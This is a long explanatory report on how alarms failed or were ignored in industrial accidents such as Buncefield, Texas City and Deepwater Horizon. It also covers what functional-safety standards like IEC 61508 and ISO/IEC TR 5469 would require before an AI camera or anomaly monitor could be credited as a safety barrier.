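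The Kemeny Commission said the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause, but the commission did not think that explained why the operators had turned the cooling down. Physics Today quotes its conclusion that the main problems were "people-related", including poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. The commission held the plant's owner, its suppliers and the nuclear regulator responsible for these problems.

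A different sensor would probably have changed the outcome here. A light connected to the valve itself would have shown the operators within seconds that their main assumption was wrong, and the backup valve was available throughout.

It is less clear that machine learning would have done so. An anomaly detector might have flagged that a "closed" valve did not fit with falling pressure and a hot drain pipe. But if developers had trained it on recent data from the plant, it would have learned to treat a hot pipe as normal, as the operators had.

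### What the four accidents have in common

| Accident | Many alarms at once | Harmless explanation | Misleading reading | Plant kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven | 275 in under 11 minutes | None in HSE's summary | Shut valve shown as open | Yes |
| Toledo | 3,712 in 12 hours | Liquid was amine and water | Full drum shown as 67% full | Yes |
| Marshall | 11 in five minutes | Column separation | Leak alarm cleared while the pipe was broken | Restarted twice |
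| Three Mile Island | Over 100 in the first minutes | Drain pipe was always hot | Open valve shown as closed | No |

The number of alarms is the easiest of these causes to measure, and it is easy to overemphasize. Marshall's 11 alarms just pass the usual threshold for an alarm flood, but the staff then had ten hours before the first restart, so better alarm management would have done little for them. At Toledo, better alarm management might have saved two lives, because the remedy was to close one valve and a less burdened operator might have worked out which one.

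Misleading readings also did harm by giving people a reason to reject correct alarms. At Toledo, when the crew opened a drain beside one of the drum's level gauges, the gauge's reading fell to zero, so the drum seemed to be emptying while it was still full. An AI monitor that used the same reading could have made the same mistake, and its matching result would have looked like confirmation.

The investigations are less clear about the role of pressure to keep running. Three of the plants continued or restarted when they should have stopped, but the investigations do not always establish why. At Toledo, written procedures allowed any qualified operator to shut down an unsafe unit, and some staff told CSB that they felt free to stop work. The operator's "we can get this" suggests confidence more than fear of a manager. At Marshall, there were deliveries to make, but people who believed there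 was a vapour pocket in the line would have restarted it without any pressure from managers. A company that responds to such accidents only by telling staff that they may stop work may therefore not be addressing the main cause.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports rarely include cases in which the same conditions ended safely, but the Toledo report does. From January to March 2022, the console averaged about five to eight alarms an hour, or roughly 13,500 in total. In July, when the refinery was starting up after maintenance, the console was in alarm flood for nearly 98 hours, or 13 per cent of the month. On the day of the fire, it was in flood for 16.5 hours. The July floods did not end in a fatal accident, so a flood alone is a poor predictor of one, even though it makes a mistake more likely.

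A similar overflow had happened at Toledo in 2019, when operators opened the same valve during an upset and naphtha took much the same route into the fuel gas drum. That crew drained the naphtha to the flare system and the sewer, changed the crude oil feed to make less naphtha and partly closed the valve. The company investigated but did not add automatic protection against another overflow or effectively warn the control-room operators. The public learned the details only because CSB investigated the 2022 deaths. If nobody had died, the two overflows might have looked like evidence that the refinery's operators could handle the problem.

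Hindsight distorts these accounts too. An investigator at Toledo knows that the drum's alarm was the important one, but the operator had 55 alarms in about seven minutes and did not know that any of them would matter more than the rest. At Marshall, column separation had been the right explanation for earlier alarms three times in a year. Staff had been correct to dismiss those alarms, but nobody wrote a public report about them, so a reader who knows about the rupture sees only 17 hours of missed warnings.

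The same caution applies to claims about what would have prevented an accident. CSB writes that operators "could have" stopped the naphtha if they had recognised its source during the alarm flood. That is plausible, but nobody can test whether they would have done so with fewer alarms. Investigators also had limited evidence of what people were thinking, and survivors gave their accounts after they knew the outcome.

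Four well-documented failures are good evidence that a correct alarm can fail to produce the right action, and of how that happens, but not of how often. To measure the frequency, a company would also have to record upsets that ended well, including which alarms its operators acted on and how quickly. The refinery's present owner has taken a first step. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, it now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. These records can identify floods that caused no harm, but a count of alarms does not show whether the operator found the alarm that mattered.

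## What happened in plants where the alarm stayed silent?

An alarm can also fail by not sounding. This happened at the Buncefield fuel depot, the Texas City refinery and, according to one witness, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. None of these sites had an AI monitor, but an AI monitor can fail to raise an alarm in the same ways.

### Buncefield, 2005

At 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres. A gauge sent the level to a screen in the control room, and three alarms depended on its reading. At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. The displayed level stayed flat while the petrol kept rising, so none of the alarms could sound.

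A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazard sites, explains why it did not. Raising the switch's test lever set off the alarm, and lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests, but the supplier never explained this, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in the disabled position or drop into it.

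Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 5:37 a.m., and a white cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed it. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, and the cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because the alarm started a firewater pump that made a spark. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the cost at over £1 billion.

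The control room supervisors knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since 31 August, or about once a week. Sometimes they freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called the maintenance contractor. The defect log did not show the pattern, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

Even so, the supervisors controlled filling by waiting for the alarms, a habit HSE warns against. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes seven days in a row, at a site whose throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s. They had one screen for all the tanks, and on the night of the accident, Tank 912's was at or near the back of a stack of open windows.

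These supervisors had bought a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full, and one had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. They were not merely complacent. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the faulty gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot depend more on the other device, but nobody in management looked at the two problems together.

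### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level gauge covered only a 1.5-metre range near the bottom. According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), one alarm sounded when the gauge read 72 per cent. A separate switch should have set off a second alarm at a level equal to 78 per cent on the gauge, but that alarm did not sound.

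The night shift filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but the second never sounded. Operators were used to the first alarm. Over 19 startups in five years, the level had passed that alarm's set point 65 times and stayed above it for more than 50 hours in total. They ran the level high on purpose because too little liquid could damage a furnace.

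The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. The control-room operator had understood that the tower's heavy product should not go to storage, and kept the outlet valve shut. Liquid flowed in for three hours and none flowed out, yet the reading fell. CSB worked out the true levels afterwards:

| Time | Gauge reading | Level according to the gauge | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
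| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

*Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020) identifies the gauge as a displacer type, which measures the liquid's buoyant force on a hanging weight. BP's investigation found that the liquid had completely covered the gauge, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*. Once the weight is submerged, more liquid above it adds no buoyancy. But heat from the furnace made the liquid less dense, which reduced the buoyancy, so the gauge showed a falling level. Technicians had also calibrated the gauge for the wrong density.

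The second alarm's silence was evidence of a fault. The alarm was set at 78 per cent and should already have been sounding when the day shift resumed filling, because the gauge then read 97 per cent. But the procedure, training materials and control system did not give the set point, so the operator had no easy way to notice the contradiction. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the reading seemed right, and the silent alarm seemed to confirm it.

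At 1:14 p.m. liquid overflowed from the top of the tower, and the relief valves sent it to a drum with an open stack. The drum's high-level alarm failed too. The operator announced over the radio that it had not sounded, and the crew continued to blame trapped gas for the high pressure. Liquid then spouted from the stack, and the vapour exploded at 1:20, killing 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180 people.

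The operator was also overloaded. BP had estimated that running the operator's three units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions, without a startup. The operator had worked 29 such shifts in a row on five to six hours of sleep a night. The one supervisor that day who knew the unit well left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience took over. CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed. A rested operator would have seen the same false reading and heard no alarm, but might have asked sooner why nothing was leaving the tower.

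BP could have found these faults beforehand. Its supervisors knew that the gauge needed repair and put the work off until after the startup. The day before the accident, technicians began checking the critical alarms, but a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. The supervisor then initialled the startup procedure to record the checks as complete.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On the night of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico to the Deepwater Horizon. Two explosions and a fire killed 11 of the 126 people aboard and injured 16.

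Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that its general alarm had been "inhibited", meaning that the control panel would show a problem but no alarm would sound throughout the rig (Los Angeles Times, *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*, 2010). Williams had discovered this about a year earlier and said that repeated complaints had changed nothing. The alarm was inhibited to stop false alarms from waking the crew at night, according to testimony quoted in Claims Journal (2010).

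Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms. The company also released part of an April inspection report, which found no gas detectors inhibited apart from those under service. The two accounts may be compatible, because inspecting individual detectors does not necessarily show whether they will set off the general alarm, and the crew members may have heard other alarms.

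The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) accepts a narrower version of Williams's account, that the crew routinely inhibited certain gas detectors. It also shows that gas alarms did reach the bridge, where at about 9:50 p.m. an officer felt the rig jolt and saw the alarms, then took a call from the drill floor about the well. The first explosion followed immediately. The crew did not sound the general alarm by hand, although their procedures required it once two detectors had activated.

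It is uncertain how much difference an automatic general alarm would have made. Those who died were last seen on the drill floor or in nearby work areas, and the drilling crew already knew that the well was out of control. A warning might have mattered more to people in the galley, the laundry and the engine control room, some of whom were hurt, but they would have had very little time to act on it.

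The failure to stop the engines may have mattered more. Gas detectors at the engine rooms' air inlets raised alarms on the bridge but did not stop the engines automatically, and the bridge crew had no training on when to stop them by hand. The US Coast Guard thinks that stopping them at once might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. The crew had also bypassed a system that should have cut electrical power when ventilation safeguards failed, and the chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years". Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told* reports, however, that Congress was told the systems regulated by the Coast Guard generally worked, with some exceptions.

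### How a detector falls silent

These cases show three ways a detector can fail to raise an alarm. The simplest is a sensor that fails without anyone noticing, like the Buncefield gauge or the second alarm switch at Texas City. An AI monitor also depends on sensors, so dirt can build up on its camera lens, or its video feed can freeze on an image of a pump that isn't leaking. Software can easily detect a frozen feed, since two real images are almost never identical, but a lens that gets slightly dirtier each week is harder to detect.

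People can also disable a safeguard, either deliberately, as Williams described, or by accident, as with the Buncefield lever. False alarms are a strong motive for doing it deliberately. A camera monitor that raises 43 false alarms a day gives a crew at least as much reason to silence it. The crew can do so inconspicuously in the software, for example by raising the alarm threshold or by masking a troublesome part of the image, which then looks the same to an operator as a safe area.

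The third cause of silence is a hazard outside the device's range. The Texas City gauge could not measure above 2.7 metres, and beyond that it gave a plausible false reading instead of a fault signal. Nobody can write down an AI model's range the way a data sheet lists a gauge's, because the model's range depends on its training examples.

This adds a new kind of failure, in which the model is highly confident that an unfamiliar hazard is normal. Suppose, for illustration, that a model looks for gas leaks in infrared images, and that in all its training examples the leaking gas was cooler than the background. It has learned this formula, in which d is how many degrees cooler a patch of the image is:

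probability of a leak = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2d − 4

| Patch of the image | d | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Cool gas, as in training | 5 | 99.8% |
| No gas | 0 | 1.8% |
| Warm gas, absent from training | −5 | less than one in a million |

The model assigns a higher probability of "no leak" to the warm leak than to an empty scene. This probability reflects how far the image lies on the "no leak" side of the boundary the model learned, not how much the image resembles anything in the training data. Real networks use thousands of inputs, but they can make the same kind of mistake.

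At Buncefield, security cameras recorded the white vapour soon after the tank overflowed, so an AI monitor might have given up to about 20 minutes' warning. But the vapour was a low mist on a still winter night, and the monitor might have missed it because developers often train camera systems to ignore fog. Even with a warning, the supervisors could not have stopped the flow from their screen, because nobody had ever connected its emergency stop button. They would have had to phone another terminal or find a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

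An anomaly detector should cope better with unfamiliar hazards, but it learns what is normal from past operation, which can include bad practice. At Texas City, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in 15 of the 19 startups that the CSB examined, so a model trained on the earlier startups might well have classified an overfilled tower as normal.

### What could have revealed the faults

| Silent device | Mass balance | Another sensor | Proof test | Person outside |
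|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield gauge | Yes, with data on the flow | Yes, if the switch had worked | Only if it stuck during the test | Only after the spill |
| Buncefield switch | No | No | Yes, with a check of the lever afterwards | Yes, by looking at the lever |
| Texas City gauge | Yes | Yes, with a wider range | Yes, if it covered an overfilled tower | Yes, through a clean sight glass |
| Texas City second alarm | No | Yes, since the gauge read 97% | Yes | Unlikely |
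| Deepwater Horizon general alarm | No | No | Yes, if it included the sirens | Yes, by checking the panel's settings |

A mass balance compares how much has flowed into a vessel with how much has flowed out. At Texas City, liquid flowed into the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day from 9:51 a.m. until outflow began at 12:59 p.m., adding about 415,000 litres, or 71 per cent of the tower's volume. The outflow meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day when little or nothing was leaving. Even with that error, a mass balance would have shown enough liquid in the tower to fill 56 per cent of it, while the gauge showed less than three metres. But the control system displayed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

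The same check was harder at Buncefield. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, and Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports the official investigation board's finding that the tank should have been full by 5:20 a.m. But the supervisors had no direct data on the flow and could estimate it only from how fast the level rose, which they read from the stuck gauge. Shortly before the explosion, the flow increased to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A mass balance is therefore useful only if its data do not come from the instrument being checked.

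The gauging system had a function that could have caught the stuck gauge without machine learning. According to the European Commission Joint Research Centre, the function could compare a tank's planned and actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed. It does not appear to have been set up correctly for Tank 912.

A second, independent kind of sensor can help because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first. After Buncefield, the investigation board found that mechanical gauges like the one on Tank 912 could fail in several ways and saw potential benefits in newer level sensors, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (2007). At Texas City, a pressure sensor at the base of the tower would have registered the growing weight of liquid. But both sites already had a second device that had failed, so a spare sensor protects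 a plant only if someone finds out when it stops working.

People outside usually see only the result of a failure. At Buncefield they did not notice the vapour until the tank had overflowed. At Texas City they might have checked the level through a sight glass, but it had been too dirty to read for years. Liquid spouted from the stack less than two minutes before the explosion.

### Why a proof test cannot find a blind spot

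A proof test is a planned check for hidden faults in a device that rarely has to act. It works well for a stuck switch, because a stuck switch will fail in any overfill, so one realistic test will reveal the fault and a technician can repair it.

An alarm test has to include the part that detects the hazard. At Buncefield, the test lever set off the alarm without the tank's floating lid having to lift anything. At Texas City, technicians often tested the alarm on the overflow drum by pushing its float up with a rod. The CSB found that this method hid damage to the float that probably stopped the alarm from working in the accident. Both tests showed that the wiring worked, but not that rising liquid would set off the alarm.

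The effect of an incomplete test is easy to calculate. Suppose a switch develops dangerous faults at a rate of λ a year, technicians test it every T years, the test finds a share c of the faults, and the others stay hidden until the company replaces the switch after L years. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then approximately:

PFD = c × λ × T/2 + (1 − c) × λ × L/2

If a switch fails once in 50 years and a yearly test finds every fault, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01, or a risk reduction factor (RRF) of 100. If the test finds only 90 per cent of faults and the switch stays in place for 20 years, the RRF falls to about 34. Testing every month instead of every year raises the RRF only to about 48, because the test still misses the other 10 per cent of faults.

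An AI model's blind spot is like those remaining faults, except that it is usually there from the first day and affects only certain hazards. Suppose a monitor always misses one kind of leak, which makes up 5 per cent of leaks at a plant. Its PFD can't be lower than 0.05, however often the crew tests it. If they stage the same release at the same valve every month, a monitor that detects the first one will probably go on detecting them for years. Even if they could choose leaks at random from all those that might happen, the monitor would have a 54 per cent chance of passing all 12 monthly tests in a year.

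Proof tests are still worth doing on an AI monitor. Staff can stage a small gas release, or light a test flame in front of a camera, and wait for the alarm in the control room. This can reveal a dead camera, a frozen feed or a muted alarm. Feeding a stored picture of a flame into the software is quicker, but it has the same weakness as the Buncefield lever because it does not test the camera.

A company can also look for blind spots by testing with different gases, weather and leak positions, but it can test only for hazards that someone has thought of. At Texas City, a safety review had concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible event, partly because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. Engineers who relied on that review would have had no reason to test either device in an overfilled tower.

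## What would safety standards require before AI could count as a safety barrier?

Engineers can count a barrier in a risk calculation only if they can assign it a probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a valve or a pressure sensor, they take this from the failure records of many similar devices. Software has no equivalent record, and the standards' approach to this problem works much better for a simple shutdown function than for a neural network.

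### How the standards treat software

Two international standards set the main rules for automatic safety functions. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and suppliers certify their components to it. IEC 61511 applies to process plants. According to Markussen and colleagues, IEC 61511 assumes that the hardware and software in a safety instrumented system already meet IEC 61508, so the plant's engineers can concentrate on how the parts work together.

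Valves wear out at different times, so engineers can treat their failures as random and measure the rate. A software fault is systematic. It is present from the first day or introduced by a modification, and it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Markussen and colleagues write that nobody has an agreed method for calculating how likely a program is to contain serious faults, or how likely the plant is to produce the inputs that expose them. Most programs accept too many combinations of inputs for anyone to test them all. Years of trouble-free running don't rule out a serious fault either, because a new combination may still expose one.

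The standards therefore leave software failures out of the PFD and instead set rules for how developers must specify, design, check and test the program, with stricter rules for each higher safety integrity level (SIL). The rules also cover the operating system and communication software. If developers follow them, analysts assume that dangerous software faults are negligible compared with random hardware failures. Markussen and colleagues accept that this simplification "can obviously be criticized", but say that safety standards across industries use it because there is no better alternative.

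The assumption is easiest to accept for a short program. "Close the valve when the level passes 19.42 metres" is a complete specification, which a reviewer can trace to a few lines of code and test on both sides of the limit. A network that recognises flames has no such specification, only training examples and millions of numbers that no reviewer can interpret. Some of the usual checks also become uninformative. Testers of safety software record whether their tests have run every line of the program, but a single image, with or without a flame, will run almost every line of a typical neural network's code.

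### The first guidance on AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and has very little on AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the standard's software part as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry in the standard's table is narrower than this summary suggests, because it covers "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", one of several ways for software to cope with faults. That is very different from using AI to spot fires on camera. A developer may also still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, concluded that the standard had no usable information on AI.

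The first detailed guidance came from a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, deals with three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function
- conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unchanged adoption of a technical report, so it offers advice and sets no requirements.

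TR 5469 sorts each application by usage level, which depends on what the AI can affect. The plant examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A camera model that closes a fuel valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model that checks the shutdown sensors for faults |
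| B1 | Only a development tool, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes shutdown logic |
| B2 | Only a development tool, for a function that cannot | A tool that writes a sensor check |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the shutdown system must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A separate model that forecasts energy use |

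It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

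The existing rules are enough for class I technology at every level, and for all three classes at level D. From levels A1 to C, class II needs extra requirements and class III has no accepted route. Level D is the only level at which the model may keep learning in service, so a monitor that retrains itself on each day's images could not be part of a safety function, however well it performed at the start.

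### Rules still in draft

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on the software part closed on 13 November, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

The British standards body BSI invited comments on a draft of Part 1 that applies to class I software. The draft applies to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and it does not include class III. The corresponding sentence in BSI's draft of Part 3, the software part, names all three classes but does not make clear which ones it covers, so developers will have to check the final wording.

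TS 22440 will turn the advice in TR 5469 into a technical specification. Part 1 will set requirements to use alongside the applicable safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to BSI. ISO/IEC's project record shows that Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. This is an early stage, and the content can still change considerably. The new IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the document it relies on for class II software.

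Neither document seems likely to offer much guidance on the person who supervises an AI monitor, so a supplier could meet every software requirement without showing that operators still notice what the software misses. According to IEC's published sample, the 2025 draft of Part 1 requires a safety strategy to consider human influence on safety. But IEC says the new human-factor requirements apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, and the scope in BSI's version states that the standard does not consider human-factor requirements in detail.

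### Is a warning system outside the safety function?

Most suppliers would like their monitor to be at level D, where the existing rules are enough. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, argue that this level applies to a system for protecting ships while they take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed room on the ship, one model estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings. A second forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. Operators can then act before the gas reaches the lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration that can burn. If the gas does reach that limit, a conventional emergency shutdown system stops the transfer automatically, whatever the AI has predicted.

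This design is sensible because a wrong forecast cannot block the shutdown. Its classification is more doubtful, because the warning is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, and the AI therefore changes how often the shutdown system has to act. TR 5469 gives that effect as its example of level C, at which a class II model must meet additional requirements and a class III model has no accepted route.

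The AI and the shutdown system also use the same hydrogen readings. If a sensor reads too low, the AI's forecast will understate the danger and the shutdown will come too late. Separating the software protects the shutdown system from a faulty model, but a faulty sensor would still affect both.

The forecasts are at an early stage. Flehmig and colleagues used data from an open-ended test channel because they knew of no public dataset from the relevant room on a ship. The average error in the forecast hydrogen concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. If these are fractions by volume, the error is nearly half the 4 per cent concentration at which hydrogen becomes flammable.

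### How much credit can an AI alarm earn?

Markussen and colleagues report two limits in the standards that Havtil's guidelines refer to. If a person has to activate a barrier, analysts should give it a risk reduction factor (RRF) of at most 10, which is a PFD of 0.1. If a control function was not built to a SIL or an equivalent, analysts must assume it will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once every ten years. Both limits apply however good the AI is.

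Suppose a control function with no SIL fills a tank, and the company claims the best rate it can, one dangerous failure in ten years. An operator who responds to a high-level alarm fails one time in ten, and an independent automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. The expected rate of overflows is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years

Suppose a supplier offers an AI alarm that detected 99 per cent of the overfills in its tests. The company can't use this result to lower the PFD from 0.1 to 0.01, which would cut the calculated rate to one overflow in 100,000 years. The alarm cannot stop the flow, so the barrier still includes the operator and its PFD stays at 0.1 even if the alarm is perfect. The company also can't count the AI alarm as an extra barrier beside the old one, because the same operator answers both. The 99 per cent figure also comes from test cases with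 working equipment, so it leaves out dirty lenses, muted alarms and untested hazards.

The AI alarm could even raise the true overflow rate. If operators stop watching the level themselves and their PFD rises to 0.5, overflows become five times as frequent. Nobody has measured such a figure in a working plant, but in the Berlin experiment, among students who had never seen the aid fail, 80 per cent overlooked its first miss.

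A shared sensor has a similar effect. Suppose half of the trip's PFD of 0.01 comes from its level sensor and half from its logic and valve, and the AI alarm uses the same sensor. When the sensor fails, the alarm stays silent and the trip does not act, so the chance of an overflow is no longer the product of two small numbers:

0.1 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.005) = 0.00055 a year

| Assumption | Overflows a year | One overflow in |
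|---|---|---|
| AI alarm wrongly credited with a PFD of 0.01 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Operator PFD 0.1, separate sensors | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Operator PFD 0.5, separate sensors | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Operator PFD 0.1, shared sensor | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |
| Operator PFD 0.5, shared sensor | 0.00075 | 1,300 years |
| No credit for the alarm or the operator | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

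With both problems, the alarm and its operator provide almost no protection, and the true rate is 75 times the rate on the company's spreadsheet. Training data can create the same kind of dependence less visibly. TR 5469 advises developers who use one model to check another to consider the diversity of the data as well as the software, since two networks trained on the same images may miss the same fires.

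The limit of 10 is crude, because a company gets no credit for replacing a poor alarm with a much better one. The company can still install the better alarm to reduce the real risk, even though the calculation stays the same. To be credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of 10, the AI would have to act without waiting for a person. It would then be part of a safety function, and its developers would have to meet the SIL requirements in full.

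### How many tests would it take?

If nobody can inspect a neural network the way they inspect shutdown logic, one alternative is to run enough tests to establish its probability of failure on demand (PFD). TR 5469 lists this method, called probabilistic testing, as applicable to AI. Developers have to define the target probability and specify tests that cover the intended task and check for unintended behaviour.

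Suppose a monitor misses a share p of hazards. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below p, the company needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| PFD to demonstrate | Tests without a miss | Time at one real fire a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 2.4 years |
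| Below 0.01 | 299 | 25 years |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | 250 years |

A single miss raises the requirement for the middle row from 299 tests to about 470. Real accidents are too rare to supply that many, even across an industry. At the US rate for serious gas transmission incidents, 299 would take 23 years. A large company could stage 29 varied gas releases, which would support the same risk reduction factor of 10 that the standards allow for a human response, but staging 299 would be a major research programme.

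The tests must also be independent of each other and resemble the real hazards. Three hundred images of one fire count as little more than one test. A company also cannot simply add up results from several plants, because a model may work well against one background and badly against another. If the supplier retrains the model after 200 successful tests, those results describe a model that is no longer in use. TR 5469 similarly notes that continuous improvement gradually moves a model away from the behaviour that its developers tested.

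A computer can generate 3,000 simulated leaks overnight. TR 5469 notes that simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous or expensive in reality, lets developers introduce combinations of faults, and gives them the exact right answer for every case. But 2,995 simulated successes show only that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the leaks that the simulator produces. If the simulator never produces a leak in fog, the monitor could miss every real leak in fog and still pass, and more tests on that simulator would only make the company more confident in a wrong miss rate.

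The weakness is worse if the same simulator supplied the training data, because the model may have learned the simulator's simplifications along with the physics. TR 5469 therefore recommends physical tests to check that simulated results match reality and to reveal hazards nobody had thought of. These tests can justify some trust in a simulation, but there will seldom be enough of them to confirm a PFD of 0.001.

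A successful test programme would not satisfy IEC 61508 by itself. Markussen and colleagues stress that passing all the tests is not sufficient evidence that safety-critical software is safe. The developers would also have to justify the data, the design and their change control. Much of that evidence is also useful for an advisory monitor that is not credited as a safety barrier.

### Fire and gas detectors

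Fire and gas detectors can fail to respond even when all of them are working, because a gas cloud, for example, may drift past every detector on the site. A level switch does not have this problem because it is in the tank, where the liquid has to reach it.

ISA-TR84.00.07, a technical report from the International Society of Automation, addresses this with a measure called detection coverage. Designers can work out the share of an area that the detectors cover, or the share of plausible leaks and fires that they would detect. The effectiveness of the whole system is then:

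effectiveness = coverage × availability × mitigation effectiveness

Suppose a system has 99 per cent availability (the chance that the equipment works), 90 per cent mitigation effectiveness (the chance that the response limits the harm as intended), and detectors that cover 80 per cent of plausible leaks. The system is then 71 per cent effective and has a risk reduction factor (RRF) of about 3.5. Cutting the chance of equipment failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the RRF only to 3.6, while increasing coverage from 80 to 95 per cent raises it to 6.5.

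A certificate for the electronics can therefore be very misleading about the level of protection. The fixed gas detectors in Hilditch and McNay's offshore data caught 52 per cent of releases, which limits their RRF to about 2 whatever SIL the hardware achieves. The same calculation supports the case for AI, because a camera with a view of a whole process unit could add much more protection by improving coverage than more reliable versions of the existing detectors could. But an area counts as covered only if the model would detect a leak there, so a map of the camera's field of view is not enough to show coverage.

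Approval tests are narrower in scope. The European standard EN 54-10 sorts flame detectors into three classes, based on whether they respond to small standard fires of heptane and methylated spirit at 25, 17 or 12 metres. Separate documents cover video detectors, including FM Approvals' standard 3232 in the United States and the international specification ISO/TS 7240-29. A buyer should look for such an approval because it means an independent laboratory has tested the device against known fires.

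An approval still does not establish a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the laboratory tests only a few standard fires and cannot show how often the device would miss the fires that might occur at a particular refinery. This matters more for a learned model than for a conventional infrared detector, because engineers can estimate how the conventional detector would respond to a new fire from the radiation the fire gives off. Buyers also need to know which version of the model the laboratory tested, and whether an update would require new tests.

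### Should AI be able to trigger a shutdown?

Safety functions in the petroleum industry have fairly simple logic, and Markussen and colleagues see little justification for making them more complex with AI. But they can imagine AI as an additional trigger where only a person can start the safety function today.

The argument for simple logic is very strong where a simple sensor can measure the hazard. A second level switch that works on a different principle from the first will protect a tank from overfilling, and technicians can test it by raising the liquid level. A neural network monitoring the tank would be harder to assess and probably less reliable. Better maintenance and more realistic tests of the existing devices would have addressed the faults in accidents such as Buncefield and Texas City, so those accidents don't weaken the argument.

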